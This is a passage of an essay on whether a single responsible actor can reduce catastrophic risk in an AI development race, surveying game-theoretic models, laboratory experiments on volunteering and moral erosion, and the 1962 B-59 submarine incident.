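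A careful team that insists on full safety can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on how far ahead it is. If enmity is 1 and the team's advantage is 0.2, insisting on full safety makes it lose, and the risk is 20%. If it competed to win instead, it would cut its own safety to 0.2, and the risk would be 80%. With an advantage of 0.7, insisting on full safety raises the risk from 30% to 70%, because the rival has to cut a lot of safety to catch up. The two policies are equally risky at an advantage of 0.5. If the careful team is behind, its rival can win without giving up any safety.

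The benefit shrinks quickly as the field grows. The table uses evenly spread capabilities and an enmity of 1, as before.

| Teams | Average risk if all compete to win | Average risk if one always chooses full safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 17% |
| 3 | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 83% | 80% |

In a two-team race, a careful team removes the only pressure on its rival to cut safety. If there are three or more teams, the others still put that pressure on each other, as if the careful team had left the race. The two-team figure also depends on the rival knowing that the careful team won't compromise, because a rival that suspected a bluff would cut safety further.

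A careful team might also reduce enmity. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers pledge to donate a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. This makes losing less painful, so every team has less reason to cut safety. With the earlier gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety rises from 0.375 to 0.6 if all the teams pledge half the prize to causes whose success they mind half as much as a rival's.

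Their clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed, but the same algebra suggests that a front-runner could gain by pledging alone. Its safety would rise to 0.5, because the runner-up would have less reason to overtake it. Its expected benefit would also rise slightly, from 0.375 to 0.40, because there would more likely be a prize to share. But it is hard to make the runner-up believe the pledge. Bova and colleagues note that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

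In other models, such as the evolutionary race models of The Anh Han and colleagues, firms imitate one another instead of calculating what to do. Bova and colleagues report that without policy incentives, firms often ignore safety norms in the hope of outcompeting rivals. If firms copy whoever is doing well, they have little reason to copy a careful firm that falls behind. Researchers have also run such races with human and AI players, as in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

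### The suicide region

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of even a very large catastrophe need not frighten everybody into slowing down, because a player who waits suffers the same catastrophe if the rival goes ahead.

In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. It is worth V if it works safely, which happens with probability π, and deploying it costs I. If it fails, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. The follower gets a share S of the value and the leader gets the rest. The two payoffs are:

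- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels when a player compares them. The player therefore prefers to lead once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that doesn't depend on D.

Suppose the follower gets no share of V, the AGI is safe with probability 0.8, deployment costs 10, and each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Each player wants to deploy first once V exceeds 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when V exceeds 37.5, because the expected loss from catastrophe is another 20. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". At V = 20, for example, leading is worth −14 and following is worth −20, so each player rushes to lead, even though both would get 0 if neither deployed.

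If the loss from a catastrophe rises to 1,000, deployment is worthwhile in itself only when V exceeds 262.5, but the players still want to deploy first once V exceeds 12.5. The suicide region therefore widens from 25 units to 250. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

This weakens the one-actor argument. An actor who counts everyone's losses as its own has a much larger D than a selfish one, but D cancels out within each player's own comparison, so both deploy at the same point.

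A responsible actor may even deploy earlier. Suppose it believes that its own AGI has a 0.8 probability of being safe and its rival's only 0.7. Leading then has an additional benefit of (0.8 − 0.7)D, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With D at 50, the threshold for deployment falls from 12.5 to 6.25. With D at 100, it falls to zero, and the actor would deploy an AGI of no economic value to stop the rival from deploying a less safe one. If the belief is correct and the rival is about to deploy, this reduces the danger. But two players can each believe this about the other, and their concern for safety then makes both hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of several AI companies.

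One of Tan's two proposed remedies is a private liability that only the player who deploys an unsafe AGI would pay. It doesn't affect the follower's payoff, so it doesn't cancel. Tan sets it at 2D so that the leader counts both players' losses, though a liability of D would already eliminate the suicide region as Tan defines it. Since nobody could collect damages after an extinction, the leader would have to post the money in advance and would forfeit it for deploying without independent safety certification. Tan admits that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and expects the rule to work best for disasters that people would survive.

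The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example with D at 100, guaranteeing the follower 40% of the value would raise the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two players together. With D at 1,000, the follower would need a share of about 49%.

Tan's result depends on several assumptions. One is that the follower gets almost nothing, which keeps the threshold low. Tan defends this by supposing that the first AGI would dominate every economic and military domain. Tan also assumes that the probability of safety at deployment is the same whoever deploys, except in the saviour version. The most important assumption is that waiting does not reduce the danger, because the rival deploys anyway.

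That result depends mostly on the last assumption, that the rival is certain to deploy if the player waits. Suppose instead that the rival will probably deploy but might also wait, in which case both get 0. At V = 20 and D = 100, waiting is better unless the player is more than 70% sure that the rival will deploy. At D = 1,000, that threshold rises to 97%. A larger catastrophe now strengthens the case for waiting, and its size makes no difference only if the rival is certain to deploy.

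### When restraint pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that simultaneously choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c.

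Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, that gain is 24. If c is less than 24, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is more than 24, neither country gains by accelerating while the other holds back.

But mutual acceleration is stable too. If the rival is certain to accelerate, the country incurs c either way, so c cancels out, as in Tan's model, and restraint only lowers the country's expected prize by 24. The two models seem to differ on whether a catastrophe deters because they start from different situations. Abraham and colleagues ask whether countries could settle into restraint before a race, while Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. Abraham and colleagues say restraint is workable only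 if the countries can check that each is keeping to it.

They also consider a race over many rounds, with some profit from AI in each. Restraint can then be stable even when c is below 24, if the slower pace is profitable enough and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. For example, with c at 10 and a one-in-ten chance of AGI per round, keeping to the slower pace would need to earn about 1.6 more each round than accelerating alone. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

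Several writers think the major powers are already in a situation where restraint could be stable. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it also risks war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, so a state that wants to survive should prefer mutual restraint.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar view by revising the payoffs of a standard prisoner's dilemma. In the standard game, each side gets 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its restrained rival gets 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of risks such as misaligned AI, misuse and preventive war. They lower the lone racer's payoff to 3 because they doubt that winning would bring lasting dominance. A small lead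 might not be decisive, and a rival could steal the winning model or sabotage the data centres that run it.

With these numbers, racing and restraint now do equally well against a restrained rival, but racing does better against a racing rival, by 1 to 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, and they take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race. They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that one side's restraint makes the other's more likely. Their case therefore depends on influence over the rival, which they support with proposals for verification, enforcement and deterrence. Writing with Matthew Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), they still judged that China did not seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urged the United States to improve safety unilaterally as well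 as through cooperation.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, made the stronger claim in TIME in 2023 that moving slowly could be the best choice for an individual actor. She compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting because someone else might sprint anyway, and less carefully. She says whether sprinting is wise depends on how much safer it is to go slowly, how bad it is to come second, how others respond, and how much each additional runner adds to the danger.

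On ice, another runner adds weight even if Bob is already running, but in Tan's model and that of Abraham and colleagues, a second racer adds nothing to the catastrophe. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows why this difference matters. Its main model assumes that the first superintelligence prevents or defeats all later ones, so only the winner's AI can cause doom. In a comment, the author adds that pausing could become the best choice, even against a rival who builds, if a loser's misaligned AI could cause doom too.

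Suppose winning is worth 1, losing to a safe rival −1, and doom −9. The rival is certain to build an AI, and each AI built has a 20% chance of causing doom.

| | Build too | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's AI can cause doom | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Either AI can cause doom, independently | −3.24 | −2.6 |

In the first row, a competitor that pauses gives up its chance of winning, and the risk of doom stays at 20%. In the second row, building raises that risk from 20% to 36%, and pausing is the selfish choice. With these payoffs, pausing remains the selfish choice whenever each AI's chance of causing doom is above one in nine.

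The main disagreement is whether one actor's restraint lowers the danger, either by making the rival slow down or by removing one source of disaster. Tan's result holds only if neither happens. An actor who believes in a powerful first-mover effect, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, has less reason to pause alone, because such an effect makes the losers' AIs harmless.

### Unequal competitors

Most of these models give both players the same abilities. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues instead model a front-runner and a laggard in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Each chooses between racing, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if they win, and pausing to maximise safety. A country that pauses is less likely to win but still can, so "pause" here means something closer to very careful development.

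The results fall into four "worlds". In the first three, both countries pause, both race, or either outcome is stable and they need trust to reach the better one. In the fourth, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. The front-runner is willing to pause because it still has a good chance of winning, while the laggard races because it would have almost no chance if it were cautious.

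Their equations also give the risk that remains when only one country pauses. The table assumes a winner-takes-all race in which capability largely determines who wins (a technological uncertainty of 0.1). The table's modest gap is 0.2, which gives the front-runner an 88% chance of winning if both countries choose the same policy.

| Who pauses | Risk with no gap | Risk with a modest gap |
|---|---|---|
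| Nobody | 15% | 15% |
| Only the front-runner | 12.3% | 5.7% |
| Only the laggard | 12.3% | 14.6% |

A careful front-runner with a modest lead cuts the risk by more than half without persuading anybody, whereas a careful laggard hardly changes it. With a lead of this size, subversion occurs when losing control would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above that range, the laggard pauses too. But Roussel and colleagues assume that the race stops when one country succeeds. If the loser went on to build an unsafe AI, the front-runner's caution would reduce the risk by less.

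*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) focuses on timing. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to a maximum speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate slower than that maximum. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the level safety research has reached, and it generally becomes more likely the further that firm gets ahead of safety research.

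The firms are selfish and count a disaster only as lost profit. Even so, they may slow down. In the "pacing" strategy, the leader waits at the safe level while its rival catches up, and then both advance no faster than safety research. What happens depends on the disaster rate:

- When the rate is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- At intermediate rates, both are equilibria. The firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.
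- When the rate is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leader gains from slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

For the intermediate case, Fudenberg and Koh calculate what happens to a leader who slows down alone and resumes racing once the rival has caught up. The leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced throughout. The loss is only 1.5%, so an actor who cared even slightly about other people's survival might accept it. But slowing down alone reduces the danger only temporarily. A rival that never slows soon becomes the more advanced firm, and from then on the danger is the same as if both were racing.

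Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder at intermediate rates, because a firm that can hide its new models for long enough can build up a large advantage before the other responds. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that telling teams more about each other's capabilities can raise the risk. The results differ because teams in that model choose their safety only once. Knowing that a rival is close tempts them to cut corners, and nobody can punish them for it later. Tan expects both effects, at different stages of the race. Reliable monitoring would calm the race while the rival was far behind, but a laggard who saw that the leader was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe AGI first.

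### What follows for builders, example-setters and blockers

A builder does best with a lead that it can verify. If monitoring shows that no rival can deploy for two years, the saviour premium disappears for those two years, because there is no worse AGI to prevent, and the builder can use the time to work on safety. Without such evidence, a builder that is confident in its own methods will tend to deploy early, and if it overestimates them, it will do so for no good reason. A builder slightly behind a more capable but equally careful rival may help most by not challenging it, since a challenge would force the rival to take less care.

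An actor who hopes to set an example needs some chance that others will follow, though perhaps not a large one. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, if the gain from accelerating is 24, restraint is the better choice when c times the probability that the rival also holds back exceeds 24. If c is 30, that probability must be above 80%. If c is 240, because the catastrophe is worse or because the actor counts more people's losses, 10% is enough. The actor's ethics therefore make a large difference here, provided that the rival's choice is really uncertain. Others must also be able to see the example in time to respond, and it matters more if it comes from the front-runner.

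None of these models includes a blocker, since every player can go ahead without anyone's permission, but they do suggest what a blocker should aim for. If a supplier of something essential could hold every developer to the pace of safety research, the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model would never arise, and the developers would not have to trust each other. Cutting off only one developer is riskier. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when enmity is 0.8, a supplier that cut off the front-runner out of conscience, reducing the front-runner's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1, would lower the winner's safety from 0.375 to 0.125.

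## What laboratory experiments show

Game theorists usually assume that players work out their best move and expect everyone else to do the same. Economists and psychologists have tested this assumption by paying people to play games. The players often depart from the theory's predictions, sometimes in ways that favour the responsible actor. Most of the experiments bear on premise 4, that an actor who could prevent the catastrophe will do so and nobody will replace them.

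### Will somebody act when one is enough?

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules for combining contributions on pairs of players who moved in turn. The results strongly confirmed Hirshleifer's prediction that free riding would be greatest under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule. Later experimenters found that groups of three also do well in weakest-link games, but larger groups often don't.

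When players in a best-shot game decide in turn, free riding does no harm if the last player pays, and the last player knows that nobody else still can. The danger is greater when everyone decides at once, as in Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017), Goeree, Holt and Smith had groups of 2 to 12 people play that game for 20 rounds. Everyone received 1 unit if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did. Each volunteer paid 0.2, a quarter of what each person gained from having a volunteer.

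The table compares the equilibrium predictions with the volunteer rates in *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, a reanalysis of the same data. These rates are estimates from a statistical model rather than raw averages, and the chances that nobody volunteers are calculated from them.

| Group size | Volunteer rate, equilibrium | Volunteer rate, estimated | Nobody volunteers, equilibrium | Nobody volunteers, estimated |
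|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

People volunteered less often in larger groups, as theory predicts, but the drop was smaller than predicted. Groups without any volunteer became rarer as group size increased, although theory predicts they would become more common. Goeree and colleagues explain this by supposing that players usually choose the better option but sometimes make errors. These errors push volunteer rates towards one half, which mostly adds volunteers in a group of twelve but removes some in a pair. Extra volunteers are an advantage only if volunteering helps, and in the unilateralist's curse the same kind of errors would make it more likely that somebody launches a harmful initiative.

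Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested much larger groups. In Amsterdam and Valencia, 648 people played the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. A rescue was worth €10 to everyone and cost each volunteer either €5 or €8. In the groups of 15 or more, between 11% and 23% of people volunteered, and every group had at least one volunteer. In equilibrium, a group of about 100 would have had a volunteer only half the time when volunteering cost €5 and a fifth of the time when it cost €8. In a group of 92, about 17 people paid €8, although one volunteer would have been enough.

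The groups of three did worse. At the lower cost, 31% of people volunteered and 67% of groups had a volunteer. At the higher cost, 20% of people volunteered and 41% of groups had a volunteer, which was better than the equilibrium rate of 28% but still meant that most groups failed. Frontier AI is closer to these small groups than to the crowds.

Giving people time to watch each other doesn't solve the problem either. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all of them. About 84% of groups made the investment, but roughly two-thirds of those did so only in the last moments. The participants knew the deadline, whereas an actor who doesn't know when a danger will become irreversible could easily wait too long, hoping a rival will act. Premise 3 would then fail.

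### Does one steady contributor change a group?

Unlike a volunteer who can provide the whole benefit alone, someone who sets an example needs other people to respond. In *Suckers or Saviors?*, Weber and Murnighan (2008) report four studies of the effect of a "consistent contributor", a group member who cooperates in every round whatever the others do.

Three of the studies used the same game, played in groups of four. In each round, every player had 60 units and could either keep them or give them up so that each member of the group, including the giver, received 40. Giving them up turned 60 units into 160 for the group but left the giver 20 units worse off.

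In the first two studies, Weber and Murnighan looked for consistent contributors in other researchers' data. In the first study, they found at least one in 9 of 35 groups. The other members of those groups contributed in 1.96 of the last four rounds on average, compared with 1.34 in groups that had none. The second study covered 108 economics students who played ten rounds over a month for course credit. When each unit contributed returned 0.75 units to every member, a third of the students were consistent contributors. When it returned only 0.30, 9% were, and they had less influence, as their presence didn't increase the size of other people's contributions.

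These data can't show whether a consistent contributor makes others cooperate, since the others' cooperation may be the reason that person keeps contributing. In the other two studies, Weber and Murnighan therefore had an assistant join some groups and contribute in all 20 rounds. In the third study, the other members of these groups contributed in 9.5 of the last 16 rounds, compared with 7.0 in the control groups. The difference was largest in the last five rounds, when theory predicts that cooperation will collapse, with contribution rates of 65% and 36%.

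In the fourth study, members contributed in 12.3 of the last 16 rounds when the assistant posed as a doctoral student and 9.7 when the assistant posed as a part-time secretary, compared with 4.0 in the control groups. Every participant who played with the secretary ranked her as the least influential member of the group, so her example seems to have influenced them without their noticing.

The comparisons probably exaggerate the effect, however, because Weber and Murnighan excluded control groups in which an ordinary participant contributed steadily. This removed one of six control groups in the third study and five of nine in the fourth, leaving the less cooperative ones for comparison. Their published averages allow a rough correction that counts every ordinary participant. After this correction, people who played with the assistant contributed in 9.5 rounds in the third study, compared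 with 8.3 for people in the control groups, and in about 11 rounds compared with 9 in the fourth. The effect is still positive, but it is much smaller and based on few groups.

A responsible actor's example might work partly because many people are willing to cooperate if others do. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* cites an experiment, since replicated many times, in which about half the participants were such conditional cooperators. Another third were free riders, who contributed nothing whatever the others did. A steady contributor can reassure the conditional cooperators but gives the rest little reason to cooperate. If a third of all companies were free riders, the chance that four rivals included none of them would be only 20%.

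The number of players matters too. In older experiments with pairs, which Weber and Murnighan review, people often exploited a partner who always cooperated. In one, participants cooperated at first but tended to stop once they realised the partner would never retaliate. Weber and Murnighan think larger groups behave differently because one member's conduct can set a norm for the others. If so, setting an example is more likely to work among several companies than in a race between two countries.

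Contributions in these games also add up, so every extra one helps. Under a weakest-link rule, the same change in behaviour would achieve less. Suppose that three rivals each hold back 65% of the time instead of 36%, independently of one another. All three would then hold back together 27% of the time instead of 5%, but at least one would still go ahead 73% of the time.

### "Someone else will"

In a market, a person who refuses a profitable deal may simply leave it to somebody else. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) describes an experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech. They put each participant in charge of one mouse's life and showed a video of a mouse being killed. When people chose alone between taking €10 and saving the mouse, just over 45% took the money. Others bargained over how to share €20, either in pairs or in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers,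 and each deal killed a mouse. In the market, 76% were willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less.

With two more sellers than buyers, up to two sellers could refuse to trade without reducing the number of possible deals. In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a press release from the University of Bonn, Falk says that people in markets can excuse themselves by thinking that if they don't trade, "someone else will." Szech adds that for goods without moral significance, people behave much the same alone and in a market.

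But the experiment changed several things at once. The market participants had a trading partner and repeated chances to make a deal, while the others made a single choice. In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2014) reject the conclusion that markets erode moral values and argue that the results support the opposite conclusion.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, isolated the excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway by testing it outside a market. In their main experiment, 124 people decided alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse killed. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, each group responsible for eight mice. Each member who took the money received €10, but all eight mice died if even one member took it. A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with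 cancer. A person deciding alone could keep €10 or have €15 donated, while a group's €120 donation went ahead only if all eight members gave up their €10.

| Choice | Took the money when alone | Took it in groups deciding at once | Took it in groups deciding in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 or mice | 46.0% | 58.6% | not tested |
| €10 or a donation | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |

Every group in the mouse experiment killed its mice. In the charity experiment, none of the 15 groups that decided simultaneously made the donation, and only 2 of the 30 that decided in turn did. People were more likely to take the money if they thought somebody else in their group would. When Falk and colleagues repeated the charity experiment without warning, the share taking the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups that decided simultaneously, but by less than one point among people deciding alone.

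It is unclear how much of the harm came from the excuse and how much from the rule. If people in groups had behaved like those who decided alone, 54% of whom refused the money, a group of eight would have spared its mice only 0.7% of the time, so the rule alone would explain nearly all of the deaths. But the people who decided alone had one mouse at stake, while each group had eight. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 9% of people would kill eight mice for €10 if the outcome depended entirely on them. Groups of such people would spare their mice 47% of the time, and the excuse would then account for nearly half of the deaths.

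If the killing had required all eight members to take the money, and 58.6% of the same people had still been willing to take it, 98.6% of groups would have prevented it because at least one member would have refused. In both experiments, about 18% of those who were certain that another member would take the money still turned it down, even though they saw no point in refusing. A random group of eight would include at least one person who would refuse even then 80% of the time. This is good evidence for the ethical half of premise 2, at least among students in Bonn, but such a person can prevent the harm only where one refusal is enough.

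The groups that decided in turn also tested leading by example. Of the 30 people who went first, 17 gave up the money. All 30, including those who took the money, were asked how likely it was that the seven others would all give it up, and their average estimate was about 31%. The donation survived in only 2 of the 17 cases, or 12%. Those who went first had some influence, since about a third of the people who found the donation intact took the money, compared with 95% of those who found it already lost. But one person taking the money was enough to lose the donation. By the second round, 77% of the first movers took the money.

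Outside the laboratory, people use the excuse about their jobs as well as about buying and selling. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses, as saying that if he had refused, the company "would have just found another CFO". He added that this didn't excuse what he did.

Social norms may limit the effect of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. The economists Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested this in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), using situations in which one participant could take a selfish option that another had declined. When a social norm clearly condemned the selfish act, people didn't use the excuse. When no such norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so instead. Building a more capable AI model is closer to the case without a norm, since many people admire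 it. A developer who declines to build one therefore gets less support from public opinion than a scientist who declines to work on biological weapons.

For *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), Christoph Huber and colleagues collected designs from many independent research teams for experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, picked 45 at random and ran them with about 18,000 people. On average, competition made moral behaviour slightly worse, but the effect varied a good deal between designs. A large effect in a single experiment, such as the mouse market, is therefore weak evidence about competition elsewhere.

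### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to compete in a race with a safety risk, and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.

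Choosing Unsafe also earned a company more in each round. When both companies chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and when both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. When their choices differed, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it would last nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied shared the prize.

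A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table gives the average earnings per company, calculated from these rules, if each company sticks to one choice.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One always Unsafe, the other always Safe |
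|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 and 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 and 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 and 5 |

With a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless companies do slightly better than two careful ones, so neither has much reason to be careful. At 90%, two reckless companies lose most of what they could have earned. Yet people chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%, compared with 64% at 10%.

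Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They also expected that participants' general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict how often participants chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Behaviour was clearly more reckless only in the 10% condition, which they added later.

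Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. In one of their models, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. If this reflects cause and effect, restraint could spread in the same way as recklessness, which would help someone trying to set an example. But the two players in a pair may also become more or less reckless together for other reasons. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the link is weaker and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). They caution that none of these patterns establishes causation.

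The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest model, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the model leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated chance of choosing it again was slightly higher for leaders than for laggards. Leaders were also slightly more likely to choose Unsafe in a simpler model that ignores the players' previous combination of moves, but the difference was not significant. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to Roussel and colleagues' claim that front-runners are cautious and laggards reckless.

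Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model to see which strategies would spread in such a race. Each player follows one of four strategies. One is to always play Safe, and another is to always play Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. From time to time, a player compares its earnings f_B with another player's earnings f_A and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B))). The larger β is, the more reliably players copy those who earn more. Players also occasionally switch to a random strategy.

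When β is large, always Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, the copier that starts with Unsafe does best at 60%, and the copier that starts with Safe does best at 90%. At 90%, two copiers that start with Safe earn 59 units each, as much as two players who are always Safe. But against a rival who is always Unsafe, the copier earns about 17 units and the always Safe player only 5. So even when recklessness is very risky, an actor who stays careful regardless of what rivals do, as premise 4 requires, does worse than one who is careful only as long as its rivals are.

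The model matches the participants' behaviour best when β is only 0.01. At that value, a player who sees another strategy earn 50 units more adopts it only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a strategy that earns the same. The participants therefore behaved much more randomly than players who reliably imitate success. None of the four strategies depends on whether a player is ahead or behind, so the model adds no evidence for the claim about falling behind.

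### From participants to states and companies

Most of these participants were students or online workers who played for small sums. Higher stakes could make people more careful or less. Kopányi-Peuker's groups of three were less likely to produce a volunteer when volunteering cost more, and a company that gives up its lead in AI could lose billions. But its leaders could also lose their lives in a catastrophe, and an experiment that pays €10 can't reproduce that choice.

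The heads of companies and governments are also not a random sample of the population. If Yudkowsky is right that the AI industry selects people who are blind to difficulties, its leaders would be less likely than Falk's students to refuse on principle. Competitors could take the place of a seller who refused in the mouse market, but none of the experiments included an owner who could replace a reluctant manager, as Google could replace Hassabis.

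Other features of the laboratory make cooperation harder than it is outside. Most participants were anonymous and couldn't talk to each other, make agreements or inspect what the others were doing. Weber and Murnighan excluded two groups from their fourth study because the members knew each other well. Leaders of rival AI companies often know each other, and they can make public promises they would be embarrassed to break.

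The participants also had an easier task than a real rescuer, because the experimenters told them which choice was responsible and what it would achieve. A single volunteer always succeeded, and Safe development was always safe. The experiments can therefore measure how often people are willing to help, but not whether they would be competent to. In the AI race, a reckless winner who had an accident lost only its own earnings. Careful players had nothing to fear from a rival's accident, so the experiment could not test Tan's saviour premium.

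## Historical cases of people, states and firms that acted alone

A few officers, officials and scientists are famous for saving the world. Most of them did it by blocking something, so how much they prevented depends largely on what each had the power to stop.

### Who could fire the torpedo?

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba. The US Navy did not know that each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. By 27 October, American ships and aircraft enforcing the blockade of Cuba had cornered one of the submarines, B-59, and were dropping small explosive charges to signal it to surface. Washington had told Moscow in advance what the signal would be, but the Soviet commanders later said they never received the notice, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified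 records. B-59's batteries were almost flat, the temperature inside was above 45°C, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow.

The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he describes Savitsky shouting that war might already have begun and ordering the nuclear torpedo made ready. Orlov says Savitsky then consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and decided to surface, but does not mention a vote or a veto.

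A second scare followed on the surface that night, when American aircraft flew low over the submarine with searchlights on and guns firing. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said that Savitsky took this for an attack, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. The signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway and delayed Savitsky. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. But in Peace News's retelling of an account by Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59, Savitsky got down to the control room and gave the order there, and Arkhipov had to shout down to stop the preparations.

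Neither Ketov nor Leonenko witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public statement, a 1997 talk published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he left out both the nuclear order and his own part. He said the lights had so dazzled the captain that he "physically could not give any orders", and that it then became clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov had a motive for playing the incident down, since he regarded the first press report as part of a plot to discredit the Soviet armed forces. But other submarine commanders also doubted Orlov's story (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). The Russian files on the operation remain closed.

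The claim that Arkhipov blocked a nuclear launch depends on a rule requiring other officers' consent. In the usual version, a captain could fire the nuclear torpedo only if all three senior officers on board agreed. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives this version but includes a warning that the details are controversial. According to The Past's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, the three-officer rule applied only to B-59, and the other submarines needed two officers to agree. Svetlana Savranskaya, who directs the Russian programmes of the National Security Archive, also says that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order.

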